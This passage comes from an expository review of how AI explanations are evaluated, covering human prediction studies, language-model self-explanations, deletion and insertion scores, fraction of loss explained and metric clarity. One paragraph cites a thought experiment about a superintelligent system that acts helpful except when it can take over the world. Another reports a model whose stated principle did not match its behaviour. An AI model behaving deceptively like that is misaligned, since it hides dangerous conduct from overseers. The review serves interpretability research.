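| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient-Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

An asterisk marks methods that were significantly better than no map. In the husky scenario, people without maps predicted the model's output correctly 62% of the time on average, compared with 82% for people trained with Grad-CAM. Control maps did not help, so the benefit came from the information about the model in the real maps rather than from having something extra to look at.

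The ranking changed with the task. Saliency tied for last among the six methods on the huskies and tied for first on the leaves, and only SmoothGrad was significantly useful on both. No method beat the baseline on the foxes. On the leaves, Integrated Gradients scored 1.11, which was statistically significant, and Grad-CAM scored 1.10, which was not, but such a small difference is no reason to prefer Integrated Gradients. With 30 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

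### Does fidelity predict usefulness?

If more faithful explanations were always more useful, researchers could measure fidelity by computer instead of recruiting 1,150 people. Colin and colleagues therefore compared the utility scores with Deletion, a common computed score for fidelity. Deletion removes the pixels that a map marks as most important and measures how quickly the model's confidence drops. A fast drop counts as evidence that the map identified the pixels the model relies on.

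The similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes predicted the maps' failure on the foxes better than fidelity or complexity, neither of which explained it. A map might show that the model uses a fox's ears, but if both kinds of fox have ears, the viewer also needs to know what about the ears matters. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers looked for it after seeing the results. In the two scenarios where maps helped, fidelity had a weak and perhaps even negative relationship with usefulness, and some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful.

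Six methods in three scenarios give only 18 points to compare, and the methods differ in much besides fidelity. For example, Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and easy to take in, which may have helped more than any loss of fidelity hurt. Isolating the effect of fidelity would require varying it while keeping everything else the same.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, ran an experiment with 200 people and a simulated AI. Participants saw a jagged line and predicted whether the AI would put it in class A or class B. A peak somewhere in the line meant A and a valley meant B, but the line had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heat map to show them where to look. The researchers shifted the heat map so that it overlapped the right region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more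 without feedback. They kept the heat map during the test, but it couldn't give away the answer because it marked only the place, not whether there was a peak or a valley.

| Overlap with the right region | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. Scores clearly fell when overlap was reduced from 100% to 70%, and a further reduction to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, because the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 15 points to a small gain. So fidelity matters, but people learn almost nothing once it falls low enough, and small differences at high fidelity might not be detectable. This may partly explain why Colin and colleagues found no clear relationship among real methods.

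Baer and colleagues report differences in accuracy, not ratios. They had no group without a heat map, so their results show how much less accurate people were with a wrong map than with a correct one, but not how much a correct map helps in the first place. They also asked people to describe the pattern the AI used. Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct maps named it, and some who predicted the AI well described the wrong pattern. A good score on a simulation task is better evidence of understanding than fast agreement, but a person can get one without being able to state the rule.

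### The two measures against the four requirements

Both measures allow comparisons within a task, since both teams also tested people without explanations and people with uninformative ones. Comparisons between tasks are much less reliable. Bits per second depend partly on the number of possible answers, although Schmidt and Biessmann hope the measure will make results comparable across tasks. An answer that picks one of nine categories can carry up to 3.2 bits, while a yes-or-no answer can carry only one. This helps to explain why people without explanations transferred nearly eight times as much information per second on books as on reviews. The utility score also depends on how well people do unaided. On the leaves, where they were already right 75% of the time, even perfect predictions would have given a utility of only 1.33, whereas Grad-CAM scored 1.34 on the huskies even though participants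 made many mistakes.

The information transfer rate does worst on understandability. A manager who reads "0.072 bits per second" has nothing to compare it with. The unit can also mislead people who know what a bit is. Schmidt and Biessmann report that explanations more than doubled productivity, because workers' answers on reviews carried 113% more information per second about the truth. Correct labels per minute rose by 45%, from about 5.3 to 7.6. An employer who pays by the label would probably expect "productivity" to mean the second figure. A utility of 1.34 is far easier to explain, because it means that people predicted the model correctly about a third more often.

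Both measures are ratios or rates, and both have the baseline in the denominator when the information transfer rate is expressed as an increase. Unlike the information transfer rate, the utility score ignores time, so a map that people understand at a glance gets no more credit than one they have to puzzle over.

The information transfer rate is behaviour-changing for a company that wants reviews labelled quickly, because it would lead the company to choose COVAR. The trust coefficient would give the company a reason not to choose it where independent judgement matters. The utility score meets the behaviour-changing requirement less well than it meets the others. Because the ranking of methods changed between scenarios, a developer with a new task still doesn't know which to pick. The score also doesn't record whether people would act on what they learned. Someone who correctly predicts that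 the model will answer "wolf" for every snowy picture may not have realised that the model has a fault or that nobody should deploy it. In the study that first used the husky example, people said whether they trusted the model before and after seeing explanations, which is closer to a decision but still an opinion. In a combined test, participants could predict the model's answers and then choose whether to approve the model or send it back.

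### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model's explanation of its own answer may not describe what led to that answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of whether such explanations help predict the model's behavior, using 18 models from five families, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

Each model read a short profile, such as a description of a patient, answered a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. A second language model, the predictor, saw the original profile and answer and predicted the first model's answer for another profile that differed in one or two details. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. Five predictors each did this for 7,000 pairs of profiles from seven datasets about health, business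 and ethics.

The researchers scored the explanations by the share of the gap they closed, which they call Normalized Simulatability Gain, so this study does use a ratio with a baseline. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which closed between 11.0% and 36.5% of the gap. That share varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars to 42.8% for diabetes.

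A perfect score was not possible because models sometimes answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much of the gap a predictor could close if it always knew the model's most likely answer. The limit was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The two models' explanations closed almost the same share of the gap, 35.6% for Qwen and 34.9% for Gemma, but that was 46% of the limit for Qwen and only 38% for Gemma.

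An average gain can also hide explanations that do harm. The researchers classed about 5% to 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, explaining that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

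Mayne and colleagues ran a control to test whether any sensible explanation would have helped the predictor, regardless of which model wrote it. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gap closed by the model's own explanations | Gap closed by another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
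| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, and the researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the advantage was small. Between 88% and 95% of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the one it was explaining. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a reasonable account of how one might weigh the facts, which different models share. Such an account still helps people predict a model, but it makes a high score only weak evidence of fidelity, which the researchers designed the metric to measure.

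The form of an explanation also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) again used a language model as the predictor. It had to predict how three small language models would answer a second question about a passage, given an explanation of their first answer. Step-by-step reasoning from the model being predicted raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points compared with no explanation. Feature attributions that named the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, and justifications written after the answer by 3 to 4. Attributions that named a single word gave no reliable improvement, although three highlighted words had been enough to speed up the labelling of film reviews. The sentence attributions may have helped simply because the sentences contained facts relevant to the second question.

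The same doubt applies to the step-by-step reasoning. In one example where it helped, the second question asked when an "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, and the reasoning already included the fact that the passage mentioned no such office. One model's reasoning also helped predict the other models, adding about 18 points on average, compared with 24 for the model that wrote it. These results are differences in percentage points, not ratios to a baseline.

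### Whether people benefit as much as models do

A language model is an inexpensive predictor that doesn't tire, but the bank's applicants are people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, tested both kinds of predictor. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a variation, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

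People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than the gain in accuracy could justify. Hong and Roth report the difference and not a ratio, but their figures give an accuracy ratio of 1.03 and a gap closed of 5%. With 700 predictions in each condition, the improvement amounts to 14 more correct answers. Independent samples of that size would often differ by as much by chance, and seeing each question a second time may also have helped.

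On the full set of questions, language models acting as predictors gained much more from the explanations, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The weaker model started at 40.5% on one type of yes-or-no question, which is worse than chance, so some of its gain only brought it back up to chance. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured may therefore not carry over to people, and no comparably large human study has shown that they do.

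Language models may also do well at such tests without using the explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked four language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a biography. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong, so always giving the true label would have scored 50%. With no explanations and no examples of the classifier's behaviour, the language models still scored above 70% on several datasets, apparently because they solved the classification task themselves and made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. This left little room for explanations to improve the scores. They brought small gains for three of the four language models, and the effect was reversed for the fourth.

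Hiding the category names, so that the predictor has to answer "class 0" or "class 1", stops it from relying on prior knowledge of what a surgeon is. But an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels stand for. Poché and colleagues tried an "explanation" that only linked class 0 to the word "surgeon", and it beat every real method they tested, even though it gave no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons. This is the same problem as with the film reviews, except that here a machine reads the highlighted words.

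They recommend including a deliberately uninformative explanation of this kind as a baseline, testing on more cases where the model is wrong, and reporting several predictors separately. Their predictors were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so larger ones might make better use of explanations. Before it pays any officers to take part, the bank can cheaply check whether its test could show a difference between SHAP and LIME. It could ask a language model to predict the loan model's decisions from the applications alone, and then again after studying past decisions with SHAP lists. If the two scores are about the same, the test cannot show which method is better, and the bank needs applications on which the loan model does something a sensible reader would not expect.

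## Scores computed without human participants

A program calculates a computed score from the model being explained and the explanation alone, so neither the officers nor a language model standing in for them has to answer questions. Such scores are attractive because they are cheap. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, paid 175 people £6 each to spend about 28 minutes judging saliency maps. A program can score thousands of maps for the price of the computing time, and another laboratory that runs it on the same maps should get the same numbers.

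Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give another reason to leave people out of the evaluation. Suppose a model recognises cars partly by the road beneath them. A saliency map that highlights the road accurately shows what the model uses, but anyone who expects the map to cover the car will give it a low score. Human judgement can therefore make a metric of fidelity worse.

A fidelity score only has to measure how accurately an explanation reflects the model. A score that stands in for human behaviour must also rank highest the explanations that help people most, and it must do so for new methods and tasks, not only for those where researchers first found this link. For instance, if SHAP beats LIME on such a score, the bank's officers should also answer more what-if questions correctly with SHAP.

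### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two fidelity scores for saliency maps. One is deletion, the score that Colin and colleagues used. It works as follows:

1. Record the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the intact picture.
2. Black out the pixels that the map ranks highest, a fixed number at a time, and record the probability after each step.
3. Continue until the whole picture is black.
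4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion instead starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good. Both scores lie between 0 and 1.

The same procedure works for the refused applicant if "removing" a feature means replacing her value with the average applicant's. Suppose that removing her missed payments lowers the model's figure from 46% to 27%, removing her debts as well lowers it to 15%, and removing her years with one employer brings it back up to the average of 20%. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of

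(46 ÷ 2 + 27 + 15 + 20 ÷ 2) ÷ 3 = 25 percentage points, or 0.25

Suppose another method ranks her debts first, and removing only the debts lowers the figure to 34%. The curve then runs through 46%, 34%, 15% and 20%, and the area under it is 0.27, so the SHAP order scores better.

The scores depend heavily on what replaces the missing pixels. If the insertion test restored pixels to a blank canvas, the sharp edge of an oval patch might lead the model to classify it as a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred canvas because it creates fewer sharp edges, and it also raised every method's score. Blur doesn't work for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

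They compared four methods on ImageNet photographs. These are the results for one of the two networks they tested:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE, which was introduced in the same paper as the two scores, ranked first on both scores for both networks. It covers random parts of a picture thousands of times and gives the most weight to the pixels that were visible when the model was confident. The scores also work by hiding parts of the picture, so a method built this way probably starts with an advantage, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

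*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharp maps score better on deletion, while spread-out maps score better on insertion because they bring in more secondary information. The paper argues for deletion because it starts with the real picture and stays close to it, whereas insertion starts far from any real picture (in the paper's version, with a black one). The argument is reasonable, but deletion is also the score on which the paper's own method does best. Studies also differ in where they stop the curve. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most use every pixel, but some have stopped at 3.6%, 30% or 50%, so two published deletion scores may not be comparable. *DocXEval* (2026) found that some fidelity scores do not correlate with the others at all.

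Both scores depend only on the order in which an explanation ranks the parts of the input, so they don't account for the reader.

### Rosenfeld's four measures

In *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Rosenfeld (2021) proposes four measures, two of which count how much an explanation contains. His example is a company whose model finds cancer in medical images.

- **Performance difference (D)** is the accuracy that the company would lose by replacing its black-box model with the best transparent one, meaning a model whose workings its users can read. If the black box is 99.5% accurate and the transparent model 95.5%, the difference is 0.04. The company should keep the black box only if it values transparency at less than four points of accuracy.
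- **Rules (R)** is the number of rules in the explanation.
- **Features (F)** is the number of inputs used to create it.
- **Stability (S)** is how similar the explanation remains when the data change slightly.

Rosenfeld turns the number of rules into a penalty on accuracy:

penalty = λ × (number of rules − c)

Here c is the number of rules exempt from the penalty, and λ is the penalty for each additional rule. An explanation with c rules or fewer has no penalty. If λ is 0.005 and c is 1, an explanation with five rules has a penalty of 0.005 × 4 = 0.02, so a model that is 95.5% accurate would count as 93.5%. If c were 5, there would be no penalty. The penalty for features has the same form. Rosenfeld suggests that about seven features might be exempt, citing a classic psychology paper on the limits of human information processing, and would count a combined feature as one if users understand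 it as well as a single feature.

He suggests measuring stability by resampling the data, generating the explanation again and comparing the two explanations. One way to compare them is to divide the number of features they share by the number that appear in either. If one explanation of the bank's model lists missed payments, debts and years with one employer, and the next lists missed payments, debts and income, they share two of four features, so the similarity is 0.5. The penalty is λ × (1 − similarity).

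These measures are easy for a manager to use because they express everything in points of accuracy. But the performance difference does not measure fidelity, although Rosenfeld treats a difference of zero as showing that two models are equivalent. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no cases can disagree on 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different cases. In Rosenfeld's example, the model and the radiologists miss different cancers.

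Rosenfeld offers the measures partly as a remedy for confirmation bias in user studies. An explanation produced after the fact may follow a different logic from the model's. If researchers design a study to show that such an explanation helps, and users are satisfied or perform better, the study will seem to validate an explanation that misdescribes the model. He argues that his measures cannot have this problem because they don't depend on the task or the explanation method. He also argues that researchers should build user studies around these measures.

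Rosenfeld is right that a good result with users doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. His claim that the measures are free of bias is less convincing, because somebody has to choose λ and c. A researcher who favours long lists of rules can choose values that leave the first five rules unpenalised. Rosenfeld suggests using user studies to set these values, which would bring back whatever bias such studies have. User studies can also produce results that the researchers didn't expect. Kares and colleagues predicted in a preregistration that a method called Guided Backpropagation would do best both in users' opinions and in their performance, but it did best in neither.

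### Fraction of loss explained

Researchers who study the computations inside neural networks often report the fraction of loss explained. Loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the right answers. To calculate the fraction, they run the model three times on the same inputs: once unchanged, once with part of it replaced by the explanation's account of that part, and once with the same part replaced by something uninformative, such as zeros or its average activity. For a sparse autoencoder, the explanation's account is its reconstruction of the model's internal activity.

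fraction explained = (loss with substitute − loss with explanation) ÷ (loss with substitute − loss of model)

The denominator is the damage done by the uninformative substitute, and the numerator is how much of that damage the explanation avoids.

Suppose the model's loss is 2 and the loss with the explanation is 2.4. If the uninformative substitute raises the loss to 10, the explanation accounts for 7.6 of the 8 points of added loss, or 95%. If a milder substitute raises the loss only to 6, the same explanation accounts for 3.6 of 4 points, or 90%. The explanation adds 0.4 to the loss in both cases, but the unexplained share doubles from 5% to 10% because the denominator is half as large. Researchers can therefore raise the score by choosing a more destructive substitute.

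Neither percentage shows how much a 0.4 difference in loss matters. For language models, loss is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next word. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5%, and a loss of 2.4 to 9.1%. An explanation that "explains 95% of the loss" can therefore reduce the typical probability of the correct word by a third. As with other ratios, the remedy is to report the raw values, here all three losses.

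An explanation that accounts for 99.9% of the loss can still leave out important behavior. In a thought experiment from an online AI safety forum, a superintelligent system acts as a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to take over the world. If the test inputs contain no such chance, the explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" accounts for 100% of the loss but omits the dangerous exception. Similarly, if the bank's model refuses everyone from one small town, where one applicant in a thousand lives, an explanation that never mentions the town could still account for nearly all the loss.

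The person who proposed the thought experiment first concluded that the fraction is not a good interpretability metric, but later narrowed this to the more defensible claim that it is not enough to give guarantees. The main reply in the discussion that followed was that explaining most of a model's loss in terms a person can understand would be impressive, and a sign of real progress, on tasks such as writing, where nobody can state the rules. A high fraction is less impressive on a task such as addition. People already know a procedure that gives the right answers, so researchers also need to check that the model follows the same steps.

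### Counting the operations a reader must follow

Rosenfeld's penalties are based on the assumption that people find shorter explanations easier. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* tested a similar assumption about models that people work through by hand. Its computed score is the operation count, the number of steps a computer takes to run the model on a given input.

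In a decision tree, each branch takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing the value with a threshold. The end of the path takes two more, so an answer five branches down takes 17 operations and one ten branches down takes 32. The researchers predicted that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the count rose.

The researchers recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of the 930 who solved a simple addition problem and said they had answered to the best of their ability. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network, all trained on invented data. Guessing would have scored 50% on either task and 25% on both together.

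| Model | Output for one input | Output after a change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People took longer as the operation count rose, most clearly on the first task. Accuracy fell clearly for decision trees but showed no clear trend for the other two models, so the unqualified claim in the paper's abstract that accuracy decreases as operations increase is too strong. The counts for logistic regression and the neural network also didn't overlap, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the count from the effect of the model type.

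The link with time is not very surprising, because the worksheets made people do the multiplications and additions one by one. But it agrees with what Lage and colleagues found for lists of rules, where complexity slowed people down without significantly affecting their accuracy. An operation count is therefore a plausible proxy for effort, at least when people can see the whole model. It can't rank SHAP against LIME, because the officers who read those explanations never run the model themselves.

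### Three families of measures for the same maps

The study by Kares and colleagues is the most useful here because it evaluated the same explanations with questionnaires, performance tests and computed scores. Its 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology. Each saw saliency maps from only one of three methods: Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, which tends to highlight the edges of objects.

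In each of twelve rounds, participants saw three pictures from one category with their saliency maps. They estimated what percentage of that category the classifier gets right, then predicted which of six more pictures it would classify correctly. At the end, they rated their trust and satisfaction. The researchers also calculated seven scores for the maps, including deletion and insertion.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
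|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Computed scores on which it was best | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The three families of measures gave different results. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods. With Grad-CAM, people estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than with either of the other methods, and they made significantly better predictions than with LIME but not than with Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation had the best result on most of the computed scores. It led by a wide margin on deletion, but Grad-CAM did best on insertion, so a developer's choice between them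 would have depended on which of these scores they used.

Grad-CAM may have had an unfair advantage with users. Its maps lay over a clearly visible picture, while the picture behind LIME's maps was faint and Guided Backpropagation's maps had no picture behind them. The researchers tried to compensate by showing the original picture above every map. The differences between the groups were also small. The study can't show whether any of the methods helped, because it had no group that saw no maps.

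Kares and colleagues then tested, within each method, whether people estimated the classifier's accuracy better in rounds where the maps had better scores. Seven scores and three methods give 21 possible links, of which 12 were statistically significant. Only five of those went in the expected direction, and in the other seven, better scores went with worse estimates. For example, people did worse with LIME maps that had higher insertion scores, and did better with maps that changed more when the picture changed slightly, although stability is considered desirable.

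Two scores did comparatively well: deletion, and a score for how much of the map falls on the object that people would point to. Each predicted better estimates for two of the three methods. This is more encouraging than the result of Colin and colleagues, who found that fidelity scores did not predict which maps were useful. The evidence is still weak, because everyone judged the same twelve categories and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between categories. A few unusually easy categories could have produced some of the links between scores and estimates, whether or not those links ran in the expected direction.

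### Predicting what people will like

If standard formulas don't match human judgement, a program might learn to match it from examples. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues built such a program, called PASTA. They had 24 people rate explanations that 20 methods produced for image classifiers, and collected 633,000 ratings. Four of the six questions were about whether the explanation matched how the rater would explain the prediction, whether it could be trusted, whether it was easy to understand, and whether many kinds of people could understand it. The other two were about how much the explanation changed when the picture did.

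PASTA's score comes from a model that can process both pictures and text. This model converts each explanation into a list of numbers, from which a small network predicts the rating. The researchers tested the score on pictures and explanation methods that the network had not seen in training. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. These are the results for one of the stronger versions:

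| Question | PASTA and the raters | One rater and the most common rating |
|---|---|---|
| Matches how I would explain it | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can be trusted | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Easy to understand | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Many people could understand it | 0.22 | 0.74 |

The right-hand column probably overstates how well people agree, because each rater's own answer helps determine the most common rating, but PASTA still falls well short of that level of agreement. Of the four questions, it does worst on the two about understanding, which are closest to what an interpretability metric should measure. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) tested standard computed scores for a different kind of explanation and found only weak agreement with people's ratings. Combining several scores did not reliably predict those ratings better, and often predicted them worse.

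Even a perfect PASTA score would predict which explanations people prefer, not how useful those explanations are, because the raters never had to predict a model's output or catch its mistakes. All three applications that Kazmierczak and colleagues demonstrate use the question about whether an explanation matches the rater's own, so the problem in the car and road example applies here too. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues with huskies and wolves, the maps were useful because they revealed that the model was relying on the background. Few people would explain "wolf" by pointing at snow, so a score trained on this question could rate the maps that revealed the fault lowest.

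Kazmierczak and colleagues also tested the effect of optimizing an explanation method for a high PASTA score. They changed RISE to take the predicted rating into account when weighting parts of a picture. When it used only the predicted rating, the score for one picture rose from 4.13 to 4.32, while a measure of fidelity fell from 0.098 to 0.033. For another picture, fidelity hardly changed. The researchers warn that such explanations may not be useful because they take too little account of what the model does. Using PASTA to choose the highest-scoring existing explanation for each picture seems safer, since this gave an average fidelity of 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all methods.

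People's ratings may be a poor measure of an explanation's quality. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations increase satisfaction, whether or not they are good or even correct. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with shifted heat maps, people's ratings were related to how well they predicted the AI only in the group that saw fully correct maps. The bank doesn't know how faithful its SHAP lists are, so it can't assume that its officers' ratings, or a program's predictions of those ratings, show which lists the officers can use.

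## Making the number understandable to those who use it

A refusal letter and the score it receives can differ in clarity. A word count is easy to understand even if nobody can follow the letter, and a letter that every applicant understands may receive a score that is hard to interpret, such as 0.027 bits per second. The ratings that Kazmierczak and colleagues collected concern the clarity of explanations, so the clarity of a score needs a separate test.

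One workable test is to ask the person who will use the number what one more unit means, whether higher or lower is better, and what the best and worst possible values are. A manager who doesn't know what a unit means can't weigh an improvement against its cost. If she mistakes the direction, she will pick the worse method, and if she doesn't know the best and worst values, she can't tell how much improvement is still possible.

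### Units, direction and limits

| Metric | What a small increase means | Better | Worst value | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information per second | More bits per second about the model's outputs | Higher | 0 | No fixed limit |
| Accuracy ratio | 0.01 more: correct answers rise by 1% of the baseline number | Higher | 0 | 1 ÷ baseline accuracy |
| Area under a deletion curve | 0.01 more: the model's average probability during deletion is one point higher | Lower | 1 | 0 |

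Information per second uses a unit that is hard to interpret, because equal gains in accuracy add different numbers of bits. On a balanced yes-or-no task, going from 50% to 60% correct adds 0.029 bits per answer, while going from 90% to 100% adds 0.469, about sixteen times as much. The unit also depends on the logarithm, and *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* specifies that the result is in bits only if the base is 2. With the natural logarithm, method A's 0.023 becomes 0.016, so anyone comparing it with a figure in bits would underrate the method by almost a third. The metric also has no fixed maximum. A balanced yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so officers who take seven seconds can't exceed 0.143 bits per second, but officers who take five could reach 0.2.

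The accuracy ratio is easier to read, but it can be mistaken for a gain in percentage points. Method A's 1.14 means that officers who saw its explanations gave 14% more correct answers than officers who saw none. A reader may take this as 14 more correct answers in every hundred, when the gain was 10. The best possible ratio also depends on the baseline, as it did for the utility scores, so 1.05 is a perfect result if people start at 95% and a modest one if they start at 70%.

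The fixed limits of the area under a deletion curve don't help much in interpreting a score. In the refused applicant's case, the curve has to start at 46% and end at 20%, so the area would be 0.11 even if the model's figure fell to zero in between. A manager may not realise that lower is better. If she does, but thinks of 0 as the target, she will judge the SHAP list's 0.25 too harshly. A simpler summary of the same test is the number of features the bank must remove before the model's decision changes. With the SHAP order, removing one feature brings the applicant's figure below the 30% limit, while the rival order takes two. This count is cruder, because it treats a fall to 29% and a fall to 5% as equal, but anybody at the bank could use it.

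Some metrics are best at a particular value, not as high or as low as possible. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, for example, treats 1 as the best value of the trust coefficient. A manager who sees the coefficient rise from 0.7 to 1.2 may assume that higher is better and not realize that it has passed its best value. Whoever reports such a metric should print the target next to it.

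### The same requirement in other fields

Statisticians face the same problem when they measure how similar two data sets are. In *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity*, Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues (2023) compared 118 methods on 22 criteria. Three of the criteria concern interpretability: whether the measure has interpretable units, a lower bound and an upper bound. Units are interpretable if it is intuitively clear what an increase of one means. Accuracy in percentage points meets this criterion, since one more point means one more correct classification in a hundred. A distance calculated from the two data sets' density functions does not have interpretable units.

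The worked example is the cross-match test, which pools two data sets, pairs up the points so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible, and counts the pairs with one point from each set. Each unit is one mixed pair, and the count runs from zero to the size of the smaller data set. The test meets all three criteria, but a higher count means that the data sets are more alike, which a reader expecting a distance could easily get backwards. This is a reason to ask about direction separately. Most of the 118 methods have a lower bound, but most lack interpretable units.

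In *Sharing is CAIRing*, Hyrup, Lautrup and colleagues (2023) set a stricter standard for measures of privacy in synthetic data, which are artificial records with the same statistical properties as real ones. They call a metric understandable if people can put its value into words unambiguously and without further elaboration. Their example is "The risk of re-identification is 9%", which they contrast with a recall of 0.2 and a precision of 0.3, two figures for how well an attacker's model performs. They distinguish understandability from explainability, which is how easily one can tell a layperson what the metric measures and how.

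The sentence about re-identification sounds simple, but listeners could interpret it in different ways. It could mean that an attacker would identify 9% of the people in the data, or that each person has a 9% chance of being identified. Some people may also face a much higher risk than others.

Hyrup and colleagues also rate a metric lower if its value makes sense only when compared with results from other data sets or methods. For explanations this would be a mistake, because a score needs a baseline. Both can be given in one sentence, such as "Officers get 80 out of 100 answers right with the lists and 70 without them."

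### What clinicians and patients preferred

Hildon, Neuburger and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ and patients’ views of metrics of change*, took the question to the people who would read the numbers. Hospitals in England had to collect patients' own reports of their health before and after certain operations, and the researchers wanted to know how best to turn those reports into a comparison of hospitals. They held seven meetings with 107 clinicians and six focus groups with 45 patients and carers. Using a questionnaire score for hip patients as the example, they presented four options:

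- the average score after the operation
- the average change in score
- the share of patients whose score afterwards reaches a threshold for "good"
- the share of patients who improve by at least a minimally important difference, meaning the smallest change that matters

All four would take account of how ill a hospital's patients were to begin with.

Many clinicians wanted every option because each seemed to give them different information. The average change had the most support. Clinicians thought it was more accurate than the average score afterwards because it visibly includes the starting point. But the adjustment for starting scores already accounted for that, and the two options would have ranked the hospitals identically. The difference in accuracy that clinicians perceived came from the metric's wording.

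Patients said much more about what the numbers meant than about accuracy. When told of an eight-point improvement, one asked, "Eight points of what?" They liked percentages, and they preferred outcomes that described an experience, such as a significant improvement, to scores.

Patients found the share of people who reached the threshold for a good result easier to understand than an average, as clinicians expected. But the clinicians doubted its accuracy. One described a patient for whom sitting up and taking five steps with a frame would be a huge success. This measure would still count her as a failure because she would never reach the threshold.

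Under the minimally important difference, she would count as a success if she improved enough. Both groups liked this option, though it is one of the harder ones to calculate. Researchers derive the cut-off from patients' judgments of their operations or from a statistical rule, often half a standard deviation. Nobody complained about the calculation, and at least one clinician who favoured the option seems to have confused it with the threshold.

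Hildon and colleagues recommend giving clinicians the average change and the share of patients with a minimally important difference. Patients should get only a share, described as the proportion with a significant improvement in hip function. The participants were volunteers, most of the patients had already had their operations, and the poorest were under-represented. The study recorded what people thought of the metrics but did not test whether they could read them correctly. The clinician's confusion suggests that liking a metric is different from understanding it, just as being satisfied with an explanation is different from understanding it. A bank that wants to know whether its manager understands a score should ask her a question with a right answer, such as which of two methods leaves fewer errors.

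The threshold problem applies here too. If the bank reports the share of officers who answer at least eight out of ten questions correctly, an officer's improvement from three to seven doesn't change the result. The share who improve by at least two questions would include that officer, but the bank would have to test every officer twice.

### Misleading names

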